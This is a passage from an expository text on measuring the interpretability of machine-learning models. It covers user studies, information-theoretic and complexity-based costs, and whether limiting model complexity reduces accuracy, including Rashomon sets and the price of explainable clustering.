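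On unusual flats, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its mistakes less than people with a black box did. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the $350,000 had all the information they needed to notice the problem, but they still corrected the price less. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results.

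Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat. People who could predict the model well may also have anchored on its high price, since they had just written down a similar figure. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and the harm disappeared. This experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the simple visible model and the eight-feature black box.

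The fourth experiment removed the guessing task and showed some participants a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the model's coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. Part of this harm therefore comes from the interface, and a designer can reduce it without changing the model.

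These experiments are large and well controlled, but they cover one linear model and people with no special knowledge of property. An estate agent might notice the third bathroom even without a warning. Participants with the two-feature model could see six facts about each flat that the model ignored, and may have trusted it less for that reason.

### Choosing which cost to minimise

People's stated preferences are easy to collect, and a count of a model's parts may predict them reasonably well. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) studied solutions to optimisation problems instead of predictive models. Its exploratory experiment, with 73 participants, found a significant link between a solution's complexity and people's preferences. But people do not necessarily make better decisions with a model they prefer.

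*Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) compares three models that estimate what a student has learned. Two have few parameters and show an explicit estimate of the student's ability, and the third is a neural network that gives only the chance of success on each task. When software chose the tasks, simulated students needed about 6 to master the material with either interpretable model and a median of 14 with the network. When 12 human teachers chose the tasks, they rated the interpretable models as more usable and trustworthy, but their students needed nearly the same number of tasks with each model.

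The teachers also stopped too early in 16% of lessons with one of the interpretable models, compared with 3% with the network. Each teacher gave only three lessons per model, so these percentages represent about six lessons and one lesson, respectively. The study is too small to show that the models are equally good for teachers, but it does show that a model can get higher ratings without visibly benefiting the students.

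The right cost to minimise depends on what the user does with the model. A nurse who works out a score by hand needs to be quick and correct, so the analyst should limit the share of wrong totals and then choose the model that takes the least time among those that meet the limit. Minimising time alone would reward careless reading. *ReShap* (2026) reports a study in which 50 people tried to work out which action a decision tree chooses in a video game, with response time, accuracy and trust recorded separately. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes accuracy in predicting an AI system's classifications the main outcome and collects people's opinions in a separate survey.

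Stated preference is a sensible cost when people are free to ignore the model, since a score nobody will use doesn't help patients. It is a poor substitute for the other three costs when people have to use the model.

If the user makes the final decision, the analyst can measure that decision directly and needs no separate interpretability loss. In the experiments with flats, |a − u_a| already includes both the model's error and any harm from misunderstanding it. But the result depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that showing the coefficients lowers the average error by $5,000 on ordinary flats and raises it by $45,000 on unusual ones. Showing them then lowers the overall average error only if fewer than one flat in ten is unusual, and a trial with only ordinary flats would miss the harm. The measure also leaves out people who do not make the decision, such as the compliance officer who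 has to reconstruct it afterwards.

Measuring decision quality takes too many people to guide a search through hundreds of models. The first experiment with flats had about 250 people for each version of the model. At that rate, the ten trees that Lage and colleagues tested on each dataset would have required 2,500 people instead of seven or nine. A more practical plan is to find two or three good candidates by measuring how long people take to predict a model's output and how many errors they make. A trial of real decisions can then test those candidates, with enough unusual cases to show whether people notice when the model is wrong.

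## Costs relative to what a user knows and asks

An analyst can use ratings and reading times to measure a model's cost for each user, but has to collect them for every model under consideration. The analyst can instead compute the cost from a description of the user, such as what the user already knows about each case, how well the user does the task unaided, or what the user wants to find out. This gives the same model different costs for different users and doesn't require counting the model's parts.

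### Predictions the user can anticipate

In *Explainable empirical risk minimization*, Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2024) consider a model explainable to a user who can anticipate its predictions. They represent what the user knows about a case by a user signal, u. For someone looking for hate speech online, u could record whether a message contains words that this person considers a strong sign of it. The signal could also come from a survey, or from brain activity recorded while the user looks at an image.

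The cost is the uncertainty about the prediction ŷ that remains once the user knows u. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible values of the prediction, where p is the probability of each value. A prediction that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy H(ŷ|u), which is the entropy of the prediction among cases with the same u, averaged over u. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the conditional entropy is zero only if u completely determines the prediction, and that it equals the full entropy if the two are independent.

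Suppose two loan officers use a model that predicts default for half of all applicants. The experienced officer's hunch matches the prediction in 90% of cases, whichever way the hunch goes. Her cost is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

A newcomer's hunches are unrelated to the predictions, so his cost is 1 bit. If the limit is 0.5 bits, the bank can give this model to her but not to him.

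An officer whose hunches matched only 10% of the predictions would also have a cost of 0.47 bits, because he could reverse his hunches. Conditional entropy therefore measures how well someone could anticipate the model after learning how it relates to u. It does not measure whether the user agrees with the model or has learned that relationship.

Zhang and colleagues use this cost in both of the usual formulations:

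minimise c(m) subject to H(ŷ|u) ≤ η, or minimise c(m) + λH(ŷ|u)

For linear regression, they assume that the features and u follow a joint normal distribution. The entropy then depends only on how much the predictions vary among cases with the same u, so they penalise that variation directly. Training minimises the sum over all cases of

(y − ŷ)² + λ(ŷ − αu)²

where y is the true value and the algorithm chooses the number α together with the model's coefficients. For any given α, this is the same as ordinary regression with each true value y replaced by (y + λαu)/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the true value is 10 and αu is 6, the model learns to predict 8. The user's beliefs become part of the training data.

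Their formula for a model with one feature shows how the price of interpretability depends on the user. Suppose that the feature and the true value both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best coefficient is 0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.19. Three users all want the predictions to have a standard deviation of at most 0.3 once they know u, but their signals differ in how closely they follow the feature:

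| Correlation between u and the feature | Largest coefficient allowed | Lowest error | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The best-informed user can have the most accurate model, while the others get a flatter one whose predictions stay closer to the average.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted each day's maximum temperature at a Finnish weather station from its minimum. They simulated users' signals by adding random errors to the true maximum, with standard deviations of 0, 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees. Meeting a given limit required a larger prediction error when the signal had larger errors. No real users took part, and the simulated user with no errors already knew the maximum, so needed no prediction.

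In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained decision trees to detect hateful or offensive tweets. The signal recorded whether a tweet contained any of the five words most common in such tweets. Each tree started with this signal and could then ask up to two more questions, and the resulting tree classified 92.9% of the test tweets correctly. They used an upper bound on the entropy of one bit for each question after the first, rather than calculating the entropy itself, and set the limit at 2 bits. But a yes-or-no prediction never has more than 1 bit of entropy, so a 2-bit limit on the entropy itself would exclude no trees. The limit they used instead restricted the trees' depth, which is a count of parts. The paper gives no accuracy for a tree without the restriction, so it is unknown how much accuracy the restriction lost.

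### Constant predictions and echoed beliefs

A model that predicts "no default" for everyone has zero conditional entropy for every user. The predictive cost is supposed to rule out such models, but a strict limit on entropy favors them.

Suppose that half of all applicants default, that a perfect model exists, and that the newcomer's hunches are unrelated to the predictions of any available model. To keep his uncertainty about its predictions below 0.5 bits, a model must predict default for at most 11% of applicants, or for at least 89%. If it predicts default for 11% and is right about all of them, it still misses the remaining defaulters, who are 39% of all applicants. He can anticipate this model better than the perfect one only because it makes the same prediction for 89% of applicants.

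The penalised formulation never selects this compromise, which lies on a non-convex part of the Pareto front. Its choice jumps from the perfect model to the constant one at λ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues propose scoring finished models by the harmonic mean of accuracy and explainability, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A constant model with the worst error in the comparison scores 0, however easy its predictions are to anticipate.

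A model that repeats the user's prejudice also has zero entropy for that user, as when an officer expects everyone from a certain district to default and the model predicts exactly that. Such a model may even be on the Pareto front. At zero bits the prediction can depend only on u, so the best such model is the most accurate rule the officer could base on her hunch alone.

H(ŷ|u) also limits how much a prediction can add, on average, to what the user already knows about the true outcome. The experienced officer can learn at most 0.47 bits per prediction, and reducing her cost further would lower that limit. Conditional entropy is therefore a good cost for people who mainly need to avoid surprises, such as a driver who has to know when an automatic brake will engage, but a poor one for people who consult a model to learn something new.

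*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by Jung (one of Zhang's co-authors) and Nardelli, applies the same mathematics to choosing an explanation. It leaves the model unchanged and selects the explanation that provides the most information about the model's predictions, given what the user already knows. An explanation that reduced the newcomer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 would convey 0.53 bits. No explanation could convey more than 0.47 bits to the experienced officer, and none could convey anything to her about a model that only reproduced her beliefs.

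### How much the user improves

Some people study a model because they want to do their own work better. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, use this improvement to define interpretability. They start with a target, which can be a person or a simple model that a person can read, and measure its expected error e on some task. A procedure, such as showing the person a list of rules, then conveys information to the target, and its error becomes e′. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

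e′ ≤ δ × e

The smallest δ that satisfies this is the target's new error divided by its old error. A value of 1 means no improvement, and a higher value means the target got worse. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher giving a student the same test before and after a lesson.

δ depends on the user's error before the explanation. If every doctor's error is 10% after an explanation, δ is 0.25 for a trainee who began at 40% and 1 for a specialist who began at 10%. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, a shorter paper from the same year, adds that expertise may let a person absorb more detail. The specialist might therefore gain from a longer explanation that would only confuse the trainee.

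To test the idea, the researchers showed an engineer at a semiconductor plant a list of at most four rules derived from data on 8,926 wafers. He noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. The error fell from 20% to 19%, so δ was 0.95. The researchers think a gain of that size can save billions of dollars, although the δ looks poor. The same one-point gain from 98% to 99% would have given a δ of 0.5. Because the test involved only one engineer, we can't tell whether he would have found the fault without the rules.

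The starting error matters as much as the final one. In an online study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 47 students used rules to judge whether patients had a disease. They were right 97% of the time with a decision set, whose rules can be read separately, and 82% of the time with a decision list, whose rules must be read in order. Dhurandhar and colleagues calculate a δ of 0.06 for the set and 0.36 for the list, assuming that students without rules would be right half the time. If the students would have been right 75% of the time without rules, the figures would be 0.12 and 0.72.

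To keep the target readable, the definition also requires it to stay in the same class of models. A linear model, for example, can be given better coefficients but not information about how features interact. In another plant process, a neural network predicted with 91.2% accuracy whether the amount of metal etched from a wafer was within specification. The engineer preferred decision trees, but the best tree from ordinary training was only 74.3% accurate. Dhurandhar and colleagues retrained the tree, giving more weight to cases where the network was confident of the correct answer. This raised the tree's accuracy to 77.1%, for a δ of 0.89.

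However, the class of decision trees includes trees of every size, so a new tree from that class may be harder to read than the old one. In an example about predicting medical costs, the target is a linear model with 32 groups of diagnoses, and the procedure adds 19 variables. The researchers admit that this makes the model more complex in the usual sense, but argue that experts can still understand it. They are making a judgement about what experts can understand, which δ does not measure.

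The most accurate model is not always the best teacher. When five neural networks of different sizes helped to train a much smaller one to recognise handwritten digits, the most accurate, with 1.2 million parameters, had a δ of 0.98, which was worse than the 0.95 of a network with about 50,000 parameters. The large network's predictions were almost certain for nearly 98% of the images, so they gave little indication of which images were difficult. An analyst who uses δ to measure a model's interpretability loss therefore has to specify the teaching method as well as the user.

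Constant predictions have a nonzero cost under this definition. Suppose that 90% of applicants repay their loans. A newcomer who guesses at random is wrong half the time, and the advice "always predict repayment" reduces his error to 10%, so δ is 0.2. The same advice would raise an experienced officer's error from 8% to 10%, so her δ would be 1.25. A model that makes the same predictions she already makes leaves her error unchanged, so δ is 1, as it should be when she has learned nothing.

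A user can also improve without understanding anything. If an officer with an error of 20% copies the predictions of a black box with an error of 5%, δ is 0.25. For a linear target, the rule about staying in the same class prevents this, but nobody can specify which class of models a person's mind belongs to. A researcher can partly solve the problem by taking the model away before the second test.

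Even real learning may not hold up when conditions change. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore add a second number, γ, which compares how much the target's error rises on altered data before and after the lesson. In a simulation, the lesson raised a linear model's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.2%. When they flipped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 before the lesson, so γ was 1.07 and the model had become slightly more fragile.

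This definition suits engineers, doctors and others who have a task of their own and can take a test on it. It is little use to someone who has been refused a loan, who has no predictions to make and only wants to know about one decision.

### How hard it is to answer a question

An applicant may never see the lender's model and may rely on software to answer questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how much computation such answers require. The models take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no decision. For a given question, one class is strictly more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first class falls in an easier category of computational problems.

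| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many of the possible cases with these facts get a yes? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

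"Easy" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The other categories are hard in the same sense as best subset selection. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

The first question, which a refused applicant might ask, is how few answers would have to change for the model to accept them. For a decision tree, the software can check every leaf that ends in acceptance, count how many answers on the path to it differ from the applicant's, and take the lowest count. For a linear model, it can rank the answers by how much changing each one would raise the score, then change them in that order until the score is high enough.

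Neither shortcut works for a neural network, because the effect of changing one fact may depend on all the others. The software may have to try combinations of facts, and there can be trillions of them. Barceló and colleagues prove that a method that was always fast could also quickly solve vertex cover, a well-known hard problem about graphs. They also show, under an unproven but standard type of assumption, that the question is harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones, such as those with 36 layers compared with 6.

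Trees lose their advantage when the applicant wants the shortest complete reason for the refusal. The facts on the path to a leaf always guarantee the decision, but a smaller set may be enough. Suppose a tree first splits on whether the applicant owns a home and then, on both branches, refuses anyone who has missed a payment. For a homeowner who missed one, the path contains two facts, but the missed payment alone guarantees refusal. In a large tree, the software has to find the smallest set of facts that rules out every accepting leaf, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of facts. For a linear model, it only has to add facts in order of their contribution to the decision, largest first, until they guarantee it.

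An auditor might ask how many of the possible applicants without savings the model would accept. Counting them exactly is easy with a tree, or with a linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers, as in the sleep apnoea score. It is hard with a linear model whose coefficients are arbitrary, although software can approximate the answer well. The count gives equal weight to every combination of the remaining facts, so it may not reflect the lender's real applicants.

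Whether a tree or a linear model is more interpretable therefore depends on what the user asks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from questions about one decision to questions about the whole model, which matter more to auditors. *ExplAIner* (2026) introduces a language in which users can write their own questions. Some of these are extremely hard to answer even about decision trees. Under a standard assumption, software could not answer them efficiently even if it could solve any NP-complete problem in a single step.

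A constant prediction is not always easy by this standard. A neural network that refuses everyone has zero conditional entropy, but proving that it refuses everyone can be very hard, since it means checking that the decision is guaranteed without knowing any facts about the applicant. A model that repeats a loan officer's prejudice is not rated as easier either, because the computation does not depend on what anyone believes. If that model is a tree, a rejected applicant can quickly find out that moving to another district would have reversed the decision.

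A question that is easy for a computer can still be too much work for a person. A computer can check a tree with 10,000 leaves in a fraction of a second, but a person who needed five seconds per leaf would take about 14 hours. Conversely, anyone can find the shortest reason in a tree with three splits, although the general problem is NP-complete. Complexity categories describe how the work grows in the worst case, and they apply to whole classes of models, so a tree with three splits gets the same rating as one with 3,000. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the worst-case limitation and do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive.

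An analyst cannot put such a category into c(m) + λL(m), but can use it to decide which classes of models to allow. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) argues that the complexity of these questions determines which kinds of explanation are feasible for real systems. If an exact answer would take too long to compute, the lender has to give an approximate one, which may be wrong. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations then applies.

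Even an exact answer may be useless to the applicant, because Barceló and colleagues count how many facts would have to change, and "be over 30" counts the same as "pay off the credit card". If the model is a decision tree, the lender can easily fix this by ignoring every leaf that the applicant could reach only by changing something like age.

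## Why limiting complexity may or may not reduce accuracy

Any limit on interpretability loss rules out some models, and many researchers assume that this must reduce accuracy. A graph from DARPA, the American military's research agency, shows performance falling as explainability rises. Rudin calls the graph fictional. The usual argument that accuracy must fall is a short one about sets, and it holds for only part of a model's error.

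### The subset argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The interpretable models are a subset of all the models on offer.
2. The best model in a subset cannot be better than the best model in the whole set.
3. Therefore, requiring an interpretable model cannot improve accuracy, and it reduces accuracy unless one of the best models happens to be interpretable.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because finding the best model in a set would take unlimited data. A learning algorithm instead returns the model that does best on the training cases. The more models it can choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that fits chance patterns in those cases.

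Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make this precise without defining interpretability. They assume that someone has judged each model in a class to be interpretable or not, and they treat the requirement as a constraint that restricts the search to the interpretable ones. The algorithm returns the permitted model with the fewest errors on the training data. Its chance of being wrong about a new case is the sum of two parts:

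error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is how much worse the learned model is than that best one. The subset argument proves only that restricting the class can never lower the approximation error. Restricting the class can still lower the estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the class, and removing models cannot widen that gap.

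### A loss, no change or a gain

The same two classes of models can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on the amount of data. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the usual rate in the theory, with estimation error halving whenever the number of training cases quadruples.

| Training cases | Large class | Interpretable class | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 | gain of 0.03 |
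| 4,000 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09 | no change |
| 16,000 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | 0.08 + 0.005 = 0.085 | loss of 0.015 |

The approximation errors, 0.05 and 0.08, don't depend on the amount of data. With 1,000 cases, the large class's extra estimation error outweighs the benefit of containing a better model. With unlimited data, the estimation errors would vanish and the limit would increase error by the full 0.03.

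A large class can have lower estimation error than a small one. The bounds on this error usually shrink in proportion to √(C/m), where m is the number of cases and C measures how many different patterns of predictions the class can produce. If the large class contains a model that is almost never wrong, its bound can shrink in proportion to C/m, which is much faster. Suppose that m is 10,000, that C is 100 for the large class and 10 for the small one, and that the small class's best model still makes a fair number of errors. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the large class and √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.03 for the small one. The large class may therefore have lower estimation error as well as a more accurate best model.

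A price curve drawn from training errors cannot show a gain at all, because the subset argument applies in full to the training data.

The gain in the first row also applies only to an analyst who would otherwise have used the large class without checking. An analyst who is free to use either class can test both on held-back data and choose the interpretable one if it predicts better. For a careful analyst with enough held-back data, theory can show at best that requiring the interpretable class barely reduces accuracy.

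### When the readable form is hard to find

A limit can also reduce accuracy by making a good model too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with formulas that join three "and" clauses by "or". A lender might accept applicants for whom this formula is true:

(owns a home and has savings) or (has a job and has no debts) or (has a guarantor and has missed no payments)

Even if some formula of this kind fits the data perfectly, so the approximation error is zero, no algorithm can learn an accurate formula of the same kind in reasonable time on every such problem unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

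The problem becomes easy if the software may return a longer formula. Any formula of this kind is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all be true, where each condition joins one fact from every clause with "or". One of the lender's 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions would be "owns a home or has a job or has a guarantor". The software can learn such a list by starting with every possible condition and deleting those that are false for at least one applicant it should accept. The remaining list accepts all of these applicants. It also rejects everyone it should reject, because the conditions of the true formula are never deleted.

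With 20 facts, each usable as it stands or negated, the software starts with 40³ = 64,000 conditions. A computer can check them quickly, but nobody would want to read those that remain. The longer form also needs more data. If the number of facts doubles, the number of cases that guarantees a good result doubles for the short formula and rises eightfold for the long one. Requiring the short formula therefore saves data but may require an impossible amount of computing. As with best subset selection, this computing problem arises in the hardest cases, and software may well find a short formula for a problem of moderate size.

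### One judgement, made in advance

The constraint view simplifies how people judge models by treating each model as either interpretable or not and requiring everyone to agree. An analyst can repeat the analysis for different audiences, with one set of permitted models for nurses and a larger one for auditors, but cannot represent a model as somewhat hard to read. Dziugaite and colleagues also leave out judgements about the interpretability of single predictions, which is what a refused loan applicant cares about.

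The judgement also must not depend on the training data. An analyst who allows only the five features that best match the outcome in the training cases breaks this rule. The analyst has searched through all the features to define the permitted class, so the estimation error may be larger than one would expect from a class that small. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

### Many models that are nearly as good

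Limiting complexity raises the approximation error only slightly if some interpretable model is almost as good as the best model of any kind. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), which also treats interpretability as a constraint, says that a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set, contains no interpretable one. The managers in the bicycle rental experiment received their personalised models from this set.

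Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to include a simple model. They first assume that the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If 1% of 100,000 models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99% probability that the best simple model has a training error close to the lowest true error of any model. If only 0.1% are in the set, the sample must contain 5,156.

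Simple models are not really a random sample, as the researchers acknowledge, so another of their theorems relies on two different assumptions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- A small change in a model changes its error only slightly, by at most K times the distance.

Then, if one can pick k good models that are all more than 2δ apart, the Rashomon set contains at least k simple models. Each of the k good models has a different simple neighbour, because two models with the same neighbour would be at most 2δ apart.

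The first assumption nearly implies the conclusion by itself. If K is 1 and δ is 0.02, the simple neighbour of the best complex model has an error at most 0.02 higher, even if no other complex model comes close. A larger Rashomon set provides more simple models to choose from, which is useful when a model also has to be fair or acceptable to a particular user. But it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the assumption that simple models can imitate good complex ones. Semenova and colleagues say that analysts can check this assumption for certain classes of models, but that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

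They also looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. For each, they estimated the Rashomon ratio, the share of all depth-seven decision trees whose error is within five percentage points of the lowest error achieved by any of five algorithms. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms, two of which produce fairly simple models, had training accuracies within about five points of each other.

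But even these "large" ratios were at most about one tree in 10³⁹. A random sample would need roughly that many simple models to include a good one, so the theorem about random samples can't explain the result. The number of good trees may still be huge, because the number of possible trees is far larger than 10³⁹. Many lenders or hospitals also wouldn't ignore a difference of five points. On some other datasets, the algorithms performed equally well although the ratio was small. Similar results from several algorithms are therefore a good reason to look for a simple model, but they don't prove that the Rashomon set is large.

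### What noise changes

Outcomes are noisy when the same inputs can lead to different results, as when two defendants with identical records behave differently after release. Suppose that chance reverses a share ρ of yes-or-no outcomes, whatever the inputs. A model that was wrong in a share e of cases is now wrong in

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

of them. If ρ is 0.2, errors of 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.26 and 0.29. The difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, so an analyst who tolerates a difference of 0.03 would now count both models as good.

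Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another effect, which depends on how analysts respond to noise:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. The variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so for the better model above it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variance, training error becomes a worse guide to error on new cases.
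3. The analyst notices this on held-back data and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so there may be even simpler ones that predict well.

The third step again follows from the trade-off between approximation and estimation error, because noise does the most harm when a class has many models to choose among. To test this step, the researchers added noise to four datasets and found that the best depth for a decision tree fell as the noise increased. The fourth step held on the 19 datasets they examined. In a further test on 12 datasets, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes while keeping the class of trees the same, and the number of good trees still rose on average.

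They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Noise also does not remove a real advantage, since with enough data an analyst could still tell that an error rate of 0.26 is better than one of 0.29. The size of that advantage depends on where the noise comes from. If chance events in people's lives reversed the outcomes, no model could have predicted them, and 0.03 is the true difference. If clerks recorded 20% of the outcomes wrongly, the better model is still right about five more people in every hundred, and the data understate the accuracy lost by using the simpler one.

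### Rudin's claim and its critics

In 2018, Rudin called it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, but limited her claim to data with meaningful features, such as the number of a defendant's prior offences. She also objected to comparing a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network. This limited claim is hard to dispute, since Dziugaite and colleagues show how limiting complexity can leave accuracy unchanged or improve it.

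Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes further and says that the trade-off does not exist when outcomes are noisy, provided that simple models can imitate complex ones well enough. She accepts that problems without noise are different. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, and very complex neural networks dominate image and language recognition. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which she co-wrote earlier, reports interpretable image networks that are as accurate as ordinary ones. The two positions are compatible because the interpretable networks are still large. They are interpretable in the sense that they compare a new image with known cases, but nobody could work through one by hand.

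Whether Rudin is right about noisy data depends on which models count as simple. She includes additive models and optimised decision trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only linear models and trees from the 1984 algorithm, which chose one split at a time. One of her examples is a credit scorecard by Bruce Hoadley, who found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, but it would have exceeded the doctors' limit of five features for the sleep apnoea score. A credit analyst may therefore be able to use a model that fills a sheet of paper without losing accuracy, but a model that long may be far too complex for a nurse on a busy ward.

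Whether limiting complexity reduces accuracy also depends on how small a loss must be to be ignored. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, a difference the paper calls a real cost. An analyst who tolerates a difference of 0.02 would put both models in the Rashomon set and see no trade-off.

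The paper's preferred approach is to keep the black box and add explanations. A predictor built from the explanations alone scored 0.895, so they conveyed nearly as much about the task as the additive model did. This score doesn't answer Rudin's objection that such explanations may be false, and the paper acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

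Other critics question whether simple models are the interpretable ones. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites Herm and colleagues, whose subjects regarded a neural network with added explanations as explainable, and Bell and colleagues, who found that simple models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. If users really understand a black box, it belongs in the set of interpretable models, and limiting the choice to that set loses no accuracy. But users' impressions are weak evidence that they understand a model. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as contentious, and reports the view that it seldom appears in practice largely because researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability.

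Rudin also describes a case in which interpretability improved accuracy. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could understand the simple model, their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues hold the data and the problem fixed, so their analysis leaves out this kind of gain.

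### A price with a proven limit

For clustering into k groups, mathematicians have proved how much worse limiting complexity can make the result. A clustering is better when the total distance of the cases from their groups' centres is smaller. The k-medians problem uses the sum of the differences on each feature as the distance, while the k-means problem uses the square of the straight-line distance.

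In the best clustering, the boundaries between groups may depend on every feature at once. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed describing the groups with a threshold tree, in which each split compares one feature with a fixed value and each leaf is a group. A tree with k groups therefore uses at most k − 1 features. The price of explainability is the cost of the best such tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering, for the worst possible dataset. This price is a ratio, whereas the price on a curve of error against interpretability loss is a difference.

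The subset argument holds in full here. The aim is to group the cases at hand, so there is no estimation error, and the best tree can never cost less than the best clustering. The remaining question is how much more it can cost. For k-medians, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that the price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

which is 2 for two groups, 3.1 for five, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred.

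This limit comes from a simple algorithm that starts with the centres of an ordinary clustering and repeatedly picks a random threshold separating at least two centres, until every leaf contains one centre. The worst case for a single point shows where the sum comes from. Suppose the point is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a very large distance D from the k − 1 others, each in a different direction. For each distant centre, thresholds that separate it from the point are D times as common as thresholds that separate the point from its own centre. The chance that the first threshold cuts the point off from its own centre is therefore about 1/((k − 1)D), and a point that is cut off ends up at distance D. The first threshold thus adds 1/(k − 1) to the expected distance. The next adds 1/(k − 2), because one distant centre has gone, and the last adds 1.

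Gupta and colleagues also construct datasets for which every tree has about ln k times the error of the best clustering, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when k is large. For k-means, the worst-case ratio is much higher, growing at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k × ln ln k. K-means squares the distances, so each misplaced point adds far more error.

These limits describe the worst datasets, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical ones often have good threshold trees. Finding the best tree may be impractical, though. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree whose clustering cost is less than about ½ ln k times that of the best one. An analyst can still compare the tree's clustering cost with that of an ordinary clustering of the same data. If the tree's is only 5% higher, the analyst gives up only that much by using the tree instead,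 whatever the worst case.

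## How much accuracy has been lost in practice

With predictive models, as with clustering, researchers can directly measure how much performance is lost by requiring interpretability. They train one model that people should be able to follow and another without that requirement, then test both on new cases. The result depends on which unrestricted model they choose as the baseline and what they accept as easy to follow.

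### Additive models against black boxes

For tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature, reports that simple models lose little accuracy go back about two decades. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of highly complex ones on a public collection of datasets. The remaining difference can still be noticeable. For example, always predicting the most common outcome might be wrong 40% of the time, and a complex model 10%. A simple model with 90% of that improvement would be wrong 13% of the time, making 30% more mistakes than the complex one.

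In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common models on 20 datasets. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), half of the datasets involved predicting a yes-or-no answer and half a number. Five of the common models were black boxes: two neural networks, and random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, which all combine many decision trees. The other two were a linear model and a single decision tree.

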